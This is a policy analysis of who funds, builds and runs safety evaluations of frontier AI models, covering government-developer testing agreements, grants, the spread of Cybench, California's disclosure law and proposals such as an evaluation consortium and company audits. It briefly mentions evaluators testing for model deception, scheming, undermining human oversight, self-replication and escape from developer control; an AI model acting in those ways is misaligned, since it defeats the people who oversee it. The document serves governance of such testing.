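Access and money largely determine who tests what, because the members of the international network don't assign risks to one another. Governments sign agreements with developers to get models early, and work with outside organisations to build tests. Governments, foundations and developers also give grants. These arrangements are rarely meant to divide up the work, but each makes some tests easier to run than others.

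### Agreements between governments and developers

The American centre signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

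When NIST announced the agreements, it named no danger more specific than risks to national security. This vagueness lets CAISI take up new risks without renegotiating. But CAISI has no announced right to insist on a particular test. If it wanted to find out whether xAI's next model could manipulate voters, for example, xAI could decline.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's agreement in more detail. Microsoft and CAISI plan to develop shared datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and other failures. Unexpected behaviour could include deception, which CAISI's mandate doesn't mention. On the same day, Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI covering three subjects, which also appear in the institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

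Google DeepMind made a broader deal with Britain in December 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives UK AISI priority access to its frontier models, and the two exchange technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating.

| Agreement | Subjects named | What the developer shares | Gap it could help to fill |
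|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | National security; for Microsoft, also unexpected behaviour | Models, often with weaker safeguards | Deception by models |
| UK AISI with Microsoft | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations | Models, for joint testing | Harm to users' mental health |
| UK government with Google DeepMind | Monitoring models' reasoning, economic effects, and social and emotional effects | Priority access to models, data and technical information | Emotional effects on users |

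Google DeepMind and UK AISI describe their joint research differently. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) includes social and emotional effects, such as a model that follows instructions correctly but acts against a person's wellbeing. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only reasoning and economic effects as the first subjects. UK AISI may have shortened the list, but the subject it left out has the fewest outside tests.

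Research partnerships can also make a tester less independent. Fortune (2025) asked Google DeepMind whether UK AISI would stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, did not answer directly but said the research was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute, concerned future questions rather than current models, and involved no payment.

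The memorandum also includes plans for the government and Google to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and for Google to try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. Under the memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for contracts. That may prevent favouritism in purchasing, but a government that used Gemini in its offices and schools could still find it awkward to disclose a serious flaw in the model.

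### Government work with outside evaluators

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, came from a research and development agreement between Scale AI and the American centre. When they announced the partnership in February 2025, Scale AI said the tests might cover maths, reasoning and coding, which are general abilities rather than risks. Scale AI later asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The benchmark came out 20 months after the announcement.

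Existing chemistry benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, according to material that Scale gave FedScoop. DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Someone who asks how to synthesise a protein, for instance, might want to make a useful material or a dangerous one. The government had therefore found a kind of test that was missing from existing chemistry evaluations.

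This is the clearest case of a public body choosing a gap in testing and getting an outside evaluator to fill it. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any domain the government cares about. Scale sells testing, so he has a reason to say this, but little about the process is specific to chemistry. CAISI would still have to pick the domain, and its mandate gives it little reason to pick, for example, users' mental health.

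Scale also planned to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. This would reduce duplication, but every institute would depend on one company's test. Sharing was also optional, so a developer could withhold a bad score. There is no confirmed case of a developer using the partnership this way.

In March 2026 CAISI signed a similar research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with confidential data. The aim is to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test questions must stay secret. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) mentions measurements such as how much AI raises workers' productivity, but no dangerous capabilities. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher send a calculation to a data owner, who runs it and returns only the result.

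Tools like this could help evaluators avoid duplicating work. For example, two institutes might be able to measure how much their private sets of biology questions overlap without showing each other the questions. They would first have to agree to the comparison, and the agreement with OpenMined doesn't commit any other institute to it.

According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluation when the government buys AI. The agreement is with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Purchasing could be a strong way to fill gaps in testing, but only for risks that the buyer thinks to ask about. For example, an agency can refuse to buy a chatbot until someone has tested it for privacy.

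### Grants from governments, developers and foundations

UK AISI funds research as well as doing its own. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, and it announced 20 recipients the following April. In November 2024 it opened a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps agents perform better on them. A bounty is a good way to fill gaps in testing because people outside the usual organisations can propose tests the institute hasn't thought of, although this one was limited to dangerous capabilities.

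UK AISI's largest fund, the Alignment Project, has about £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund made its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The research it funds may eventually produce better tests, but it doesn't by itself increase how much any model is tested.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also paid into the fund. The institute that leads the fund tests both companies' models, which creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is less serious than if the companies paid the institute directly, because the money is for outside research rather than the institute's own testing.

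Developers also fund research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which announced the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors and more than $10 million in October 2023. The fund supports independent research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and its later calls for proposals included biosecurity and cybersecurity. Developers already have thresholds in these two domains and want outside evidence there most, so the fund is more likely to strengthen existing coverage than to extend it.

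Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, requested proposals, due in April 2025, for benchmarks, research on the science of evaluation, and research on how outsiders could get secure access to models. It expected grants to range from $200,000 to $5 million and to last six months to two years. It was willing to fund both new and existing organisations, but set a higher bar for businesses.

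Open Philanthropy named four kinds of ability for benchmarks to measure, all of which could contribute to a global catastrophe. Comparing this list with the main evaluators' work in late 2026 shows roughly which ones were being tested.

| Ability in the 2025 request | Main evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Developers, METR, UK AISI |
| Quickly mastering unfamiliar, hostile environments | No confirmed test across several domains |
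| Undermining human oversight, for instance by scheming or persuasion | Developers, Apollo Research, UK AISI |
| Hacking | Developers, government institutes, Irregular |

Evaluators now test three of the four abilities regularly. The fourth, which is also the hardest to define, is an agent's ability to work out winning strategies in new games, cyber conflicts and contests for resources without special preparation for each. Open Philanthropy wanted to test this ability, but a hacking specialist could build only part of the test.

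Funders' conditions also affect which risks get tested. Open Philanthropy accepted benchmarks only for agents, and only for abilities relevant to a global catastrophe. Applicants could propose an ability it hadn't listed if they explained how a catastrophe would depend on it. Tests of how a chatbot treats lonely users, and most tests for bias, would probably have failed both conditions. These limits are reasonable for a funder worried about catastrophes, but no comparably large fund has a confirmed call for tests of the risks they exclude.

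The map doesn't prove that the funder caused the coverage. Open Philanthropy based its list partly on the priorities of Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, and METR and Apollo Research were already working on some of these subjects. Biology isn't among the four abilities, yet several evaluators test it because governments and developers pay for that work. Concluding that nobody will pay for a test therefore requires comparing several funders' lists. The request also shows what the foundation hoped to support, which may differ from what it funded.

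### How Cybench spread

Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that several institutes use, shows how a grant can coordinate evaluators who never agreed to work together:

1. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for difficult benchmarks for AI agents.
2. Researchers at Stanford University built Cybench from existing hacking competitions and made it public.
3. In late 2024 the American institute used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.
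4. In 2025 the British institute used it in the international network's exercises, where the EU AI Office and Australia later ran it too.
5. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had no part in those exercises, also adopted it.

Open Philanthropy paid for Cybench but didn't tell any government to use it. Evaluators adopted the test because it was free and ready to run. The foundation also cited LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and METR's tasks as examples of tests that the American and British institutes had used.

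Shared software makes this kind of spread easier. UK AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, in April 2024 and added a public collection of tests that November. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request encouraged applicants to make their benchmarks work with Inspect. An institute that already uses Inspect can run a compatible benchmark with little extra work, and each new benchmark makes the software more useful.

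Evaluators that use the same popular benchmark also share its weaknesses. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown software flaws. When a shared test becomes too easy, every evaluator that relies on it needs a replacement at about the same time.

The same process could help fill a gap in testing. If a funder paid for a good public test of privacy or emotional dependence, institutes might adopt it without anyone assigning them the subject. So far, the tests that have spread this way have mostly added evaluators to domains that already had some.

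### What California makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Under most of the agreements above, companies and governments share information with each other rather than with the public.

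The Act names domains only in its definition of catastrophic risk. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The harm must also be very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Bias and emotional dependence would rarely qualify.

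Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Act does not require an outside evaluator for any of these domains. A developer could comply by disclosing that it used no third parties. If it used several, it could describe their involvement in general terms, and readers might not learn whether any of them had tested for hacking.

Other state legislation is mostly narrower. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes state legislatures as concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions. Laws on those subjects could cover harms to ordinary users that California's Act leaves out, but a duty to protect users doesn't necessarily require a developer to bring in an outside tester.

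### Confidential tests and terms

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. The centre's public list includes assessments of only a handful of models. An independent evaluator deciding what to test next therefore can't tell which domains most of that work covered, and could easily repeat it.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would see the details of the White House's unpublished framework for testing new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that were not briefed could struggle to decide whether to take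 part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

Scale also kept DualChem's questions private. This protects its results but probably prevents the test from spreading as Cybench did, because other evaluators can't simply download the questions and run them. A funder may have to choose between a test that many evaluators can use and one that stays reliable for longer.

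### Access that depends on goodwill

Most of these agreements are voluntary, and governments as well as developers can disrupt them. In October 2026 the Trump administration reversed an earlier request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not give new models to UK AISI before release. The Telegraph reported the reversal, and The Straits Times relayed it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The account does not establish how long the request had been in force or which tests it delayed.

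Britain's 36-month memorandum with Google DeepMind isn't legally binding, so it would have offered little protection against such a request. If the US government had kept the British institute out, CAISI could have continued early hacking tests, but probably not early tests for self-replication.

Voluntary agreements can still come with strong pressure. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before they became available again. This precedent gives developers a good reason to cooperate with CAISSI. But the government acted over a security concern, and it seems unlikely to use the same power to obtain a test for emotional dependence.

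The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI accepted broad requirements for outside assessment. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball.

In December the companies added deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published dates come with no list of risks the auditors must examine. A company could have its auditor run tests that no one else has run, or check tests that others have already run.

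### The same few recipients

Funders and developers often choose the same organisations. METR and SecureBio receive public money and also assess developers' models. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI and, according to Isaac and Larter, for Google DeepMind. Irregular has worked with AISI on how computing budgets affect the results of hacking tests.

Several contracts with one evaluator provide less independence than the same number with different evaluators, even though each choice may make sense on its own.

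The new auditing commitments will show whether other organisations can do this work. Six companies need auditors by the same date, and METR, one of the most experienced candidates, doesn't accept payment from AI companies. The six companies may turn to accounting or cybersecurity firms. These firms know how to inspect a company's controls, but most would have to learn how to test a model for scheming.

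## Proposals for assigning tests to evaluators

Six developers must each hire an auditor by December 31, but no published rule makes anyone responsible for checking that the six audits together cover every serious risk. Researchers have proposed several ways to assign tests to evaluators. Some have drawn up criteria for deciding who should build a given test. Others want a new body to assign the work, pay for it or share what testers find.

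### Criteria for choosing who develops a test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed criteria for deciding who should create a test. The people who create a test may not be the ones who run it, but the two jobs are hard to separate. People often need to know how a test was developed before they can interpret its scores, and working out how to get the best performance from a particular model can take as much access as testing it.

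They compare four ways of developing tests:

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | High cost; does little to help other evaluators grow |
| An institute with contracted experts | Specialist skill, easy oversight, access to classified information | High cost; the partners have to coordinate |
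| Third parties with grants | More evaluators, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer of the model | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark is an example of joint development with an institute, and the hacking benchmark Cybench came from a grant.

Four of the criteria for choosing among these depend on the risk:

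- **Expertise:** how rare the necessary knowledge is.
- **Secrecy:** whether the work needs classified information.
- **Urgency:** whether serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. If so, the fastest evaluator should do the work.
- **Incentives:** whether the evaluator wants to prevent the harm as much as the public does.

The other four depend on the method:

- **Access:** how much of the model the evaluator needs to see or modify.
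- **Cost:** including experts' time and computing.
- **Technical skill:** for example, in prompting models or studying their internal workings.
- **Verifiability:** whether a public body could confirm that the test works.

The paper's abstract and summary mention nine criteria, but the numbered list in the body has only these eight. The worked examples also include a rating for how uncertain the risk is, which may once have been the ninth criterion.

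Decision-makers apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask who is capable of developing the test, which in the examples depends on expertise, secrecy and access. They then ask which capable candidate is most suitable. The paper mentions three questions for this second step but numbers only two: who would produce an effective test fastest, and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. Under independence, it adds that if a candidate's interests differ from the public's, decision-makers should ask whether and how soon a public body would notice that a test didn't work.

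### The three worked examples

One example is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Testers have almost complete access to the model's internals when they attack it. They need rare skills and possibly classified information, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes run the test.

Another test would check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon using public information. Researchers would measure how much better people do with the model than without it. This requires experts in biology but no classified information, and usually no special access. Because a model might help in many ways and nobody knows which matter most, the paper recommends funding several third parties, and possibly requiring companies to develop tests that others can verify.

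The paper's main text is less firm about this test, leaving the choice to decision-makers, depending on how urgent and important they think the test is. It also assumes that the study would be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. This seems optimistic, because a set of human baselines for long software tasks can cost more than $1 million.

The third example is testing for misuse in hacking, where testers can only send requests to the model and read its replies. Both governments and companies have the expertise, and most of the information is not classified. The paper again recommends funded third parties for the testing, possibly with duties on companies as well.

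Secrecy and cost could favour a government for a different kind of hacking test. A benchmark built on unpublished software flaws would be expensive, and the NSA can use attack methods that it would never share with a contractor. The framework allows for this because it pairs each risk with a method, so the earlier example does not mean that third parties should develop all hacking tests.

### Trying the criteria on emotional dependence

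The paper does not examine emotional dependence on chatbots in detail. A government might want a six-month trial of several thousand users that limits how much some of them can use a chatbot and measures how their friendships change.

At least three candidates could run such a trial. University psychologists know how to run one, UK AISI has already run randomised trials on the subject, and a developer has researchers and records of how people use its product. The trial requires no classified information and no access beyond the public version of the chatbot. Most small evaluators could not afford the trial without a grant.

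Choosing among the three is much harder. The developer would probably be fastest, because it already has the users and the records, but it is also the least independent, because it benefits when people keep coming back. The paper doesn't say whether the need for speed, which favours the developer, should outweigh the concern about incentives, which favours a public body.

It is also unclear how important the harm is. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest using the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes death or serious harm to someone's health, as a rough guide. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would count, but a million people gradually seeing less of their friends might not, although the total harm could be greater.

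Verifiability also isn't enough to decide who should run a test. A developer could offer a test that scores single replies, as OpenAI's does, and a public body could easily confirm that the scoring was accurate. But finding out whether good replies prevent dependence would take another long trial.

A reasonable compromise would be for a university to design the trial, a developer to supply records and a government to pay. The framework permits such combinations but gives no reason to prefer this one to a study by UK AISI alone. Thurnherr and colleagues present the framework as a way to make these decisions more systematic, not as a procedure that always produces an answer. It also doesn't specify who would make the chosen evaluator do the work.

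### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a body that could assign tests. They listed only six third-party evaluators at the time and identified several coordination problems:

- Most evaluators had close ties to the developers they tested.
- Developers could shop around for the least demanding evaluator, and countries could compete by weakening their rules.
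- Evaluators might duplicate one another's work and leave other risks alone.
- They had no shared forum or reporting standards.
- Nobody had worked out who would coordinate the response if a test revealed a dangerous new ability.
- The number of models needing tests could grow faster than the number of evaluators.

To illustrate the duplication problem, they imagined half the evaluators working on deception and none on the concentration of power. Three years later, there are still no evaluators working on the concentration of power.

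Developers, evaluators and governments would all take part in the consortium. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a model.
2. The consortium classes the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the computing power used in training. Fringe models are a generation behind and need equally rigorous tests, but less of a search for unknown dangers.
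3. For a frontier model, the consortium divides the tests among evaluators that it has certified for particular risks.
4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
5. If an evaluator finds a dangerous new ability, the consortium warns the others, updates its standards and coordinates a response, which could include a pause by several developers.

The consortium would also set the fee for each test. If five evaluators wanted to test for deception and none for the concentration of power, it could raise the fee for the neglected test until someone took it on. Of all the proposals, this one addresses gaps in testing most directly, but it works only if someone knows how to run the test. A higher fee would attract people to study the concentration of power, but it wouldn't give them a reliable way to measure it.

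The consortium could not force developers to apply, so governments would have to require them to get its approval. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest starting with a small trial involving a few willing evaluators and at least one developer, in case a broad mandate attracts too little support.

There is no confirmation that anyone has founded the consortium. The closest equivalent among private evaluators is the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its first standard covers matters such as an evaluator's access, conflicts of interest and freedom to publish. The standard helps readers judge a test but doesn't specify who should run one.

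### Audits of whole companies

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors under public oversight. A lead auditor would take responsibility for each audit and bring in specialists where necessary. The lead auditor could choose its own methods and widen the scope if it found something unexpected.

One proposal sets out four levels of audit. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, would take months and cost about $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year but are not yet feasible.

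The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as addiction. They would not be designed to cover structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues don't object to audits of those risks, but under their plan nobody would be responsible for carrying them out.

Even a risk within the scope may get little attention. Auditors would compare a company with its own policies, the law and good practice, but the paper's own comparison finds nothing about addiction and similar harms in California's or New York's frontier AI laws. The specialties suggested for the proposed accreditation scheme include biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment, but not psychology. An auditor could therefore have addiction on its list of risks but no standard to apply and no qualified specialist to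 consult.

An oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of American public companies.

### A pooled fund, a clearinghouse and a disclosure centre

Other proposals focus on making evaluators less financially dependent on developers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The plan is inspired by Germany, where businesses founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

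Each company might pay the fund 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. Even $10 million would pay for up to ten of the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. But a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so the formula would probably need to include the cost of renting them as well.

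The fund would require assessors to have a track record of testing models as an attacker would, and would reassign them to a different developer after a set period. Rotation would stop assessors from becoming too close to one developer. But requiring a track record favours existing organisations, which mostly work on risks that others already test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar role for the US government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers could no longer pick a lenient one. But assigning auditors to companies would not ensure that each risk was tested. Even a neutral clearinghouse could send a hacking specialist to a company whose most neglected risk was persuasion.

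In its separate plan for checking the NSA's cyber standards, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department choose which federally funded research centres do the work. Candidates include MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency whose standards they assessed than of OpenAI.

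Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle problems that people have already found. A researcher would fill in a standard report describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. The centre would send the report to every affected company and any relevant government agency, and publish it after a delay. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee suggest a similar service inside the US government for reports of AI abilities that could help both attackers and defenders.

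A disclosure centre could reveal where tests were missing, though it wouldn't assign any. If hundreds of people reported that chatbots gave dangerous advice in Swahili, evaluators would know they had overlooked something. But people report only what they notice, and a user is much more likely to notice bad advice than a hidden backdoor.

### Who decides, who pays, who sees the results and who must act

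The table compares the proposals. A dash means that there is no confirmed answer.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who may see the results | Who must act when a domain is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The consortium assigns tests | Undecided: developers, governments or both | Other evaluators and developers hear of dangers quickly; the public sees what security allows | The consortium |
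| Company audits | The lead auditor chooses methods; an oversight body sets standards | Undecided | Directors, executives and some regulators see everything; the public gets a summary | Nobody, but auditors must list what they left out |
| Pooled fund | The fund chooses assessors | Developers, with some donations | – | Nobody |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse assigns auditors | Developers that opt in | – | – |
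| Research centres | Federal agencies, after an outside assessment | The Defense Department already funds the centres | – | Nobody; the plan concerns only hacking |
| Disclosure centre | Researchers choose what to examine | – | Affected companies and agencies first, the public later | Nobody |

Nearly every proposal is weakest on the criterion in the last column. Most try to make tests more independent, which would improve the evidence in domains that evaluators already cover. Only the consortium would have both a duty to find domains that no evaluator covers and a way to get someone to test them.

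A modest improvement would be to make gaps in testing visible. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report which tests they develop and run, so that officials can see which ones nobody is working on. Brundage and colleagues' rule that auditors must list and explain their exclusions would also help. Neither measure would fund the missing tests, but both would help funders identify them.

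Another approach is to reserve money for neglected subjects. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggested this in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), in response to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American standards body, similar to the industry-funded stockbroker regulator FINRA, that would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities before release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy object that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They want the body to have protected funding for work on subjects such as privacy, and reserved seats for public-interest groups and allied governments.

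Having an evaluator test more domains itself would cost far more than a list of gaps. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a think tank's proposal for a much larger version of CAISI, the American testing centre, estimates running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. This is roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's present budget, and excludes setup costs of $155 million to $275 million. The larger centre would still focus on catastrophic risks and security.

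### The main objections

**Capture.** Anyone who wanted to avoid a test would have a reason to seek control of the body that assigns it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry that their consortium could turn into a lobbying group for developers or evaluators. They suggest a diverse governing body, and perhaps no vote for members with a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the make-up of a board is enough, because its members' interests can change over time. They would instead separate the funding, so that industry could pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

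Splitting the money is the stronger safeguard against company influence, but it does little to limit government influence. The Federation wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, yet the clearinghouse it proposes would be federal. CAISSI's closer ties to the White House show how easily such a body could lose its independence from politicians. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of their oversight board, which would make it harder to capture but also harder to set up.

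The Federation responds to the concern about delay by saying that its research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and trained staff. This addresses the time needed to set up the centres better than the time needed for each assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest more generally that auditors could examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year, and use shorter reviews for new models. A months-long audit would then not have to fit into the few weeks before a release. However, auditors would still have to use the short review to find any dangerous ability that first appeared in the new model.

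**Antitrust.** Competitors that jointly set prices or choose suppliers may break competition law. Koivula and Tlaie respond that an independent non-profit would run their fund. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that American antitrust law also applies to non-profits, and suggest that regulators might set the prices or make an exception. The consortium faces more legal risk than the fund because it would rely on fixing prices to fill gaps in testing. A fund could pay more for a neglected test without setting the price for anyone else.

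If one organisation decides which risks matter and how to test for them, every evaluator may miss the same risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want several evaluators to test each frontier model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that governments could discourage experimentation by being too specific about the tests they expect.

These replies are good on methods but weaker on the list of risks. Ten auditors could use ten different tests for biological weapons and all ignore emotional dependence because the body that wrote the list left it out. Limiting the number of certificates for each risk, as the consortium might, would make this worse by keeping out newcomers with unfamiliar concerns. A small part of any fund could go to evaluators who propose a risk that isn't on the list. Some of that money would go to risks that turned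 out not to matter, but the assigning body would no longer be the only one deciding what was worth testing.
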